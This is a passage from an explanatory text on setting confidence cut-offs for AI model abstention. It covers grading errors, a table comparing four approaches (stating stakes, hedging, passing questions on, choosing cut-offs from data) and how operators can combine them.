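Grading errors also affect the cut-off, because an operator who counts right answers as errors will set it too high and withhold more right answers than the limit requires. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 replies that exact matching had marked wrong and found that 40 were right. The sample was not representative, so the true rate may be quite different.

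### What each approach needs

| Approach | What the model must do | What the user must do | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the stakes | Estimate its chance of being right and apply the threshold | State how much harm an error would do | Check that abstention rises with the stated penalty, or apply the threshold in code |
| Answer with honest doubt | Match its wording to its own uncertainty | Notice the hedge and act on it | Test whether users do so |
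| Pass the question on | Decline the questions that the next source would handle better | Wait longer for some answers | Pay for extra models, searches or staff |
| Choose the cut-off from data | Give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones | Accept more abstentions if the model does this badly | Collect graded questions and replace them as users' questions change |

An operator can combine these approaches. For example, code could set a cut-off based on the user's stated stakes, run a search when the model's confidence falls below it, and show a hedged answer if the search doesn't settle the question. Each added step changes which answers reach the user, so a cut-off chosen for the model alone no longer guarantees the whole system's error rate. The operator would have to test the full sequence on fresh questions.
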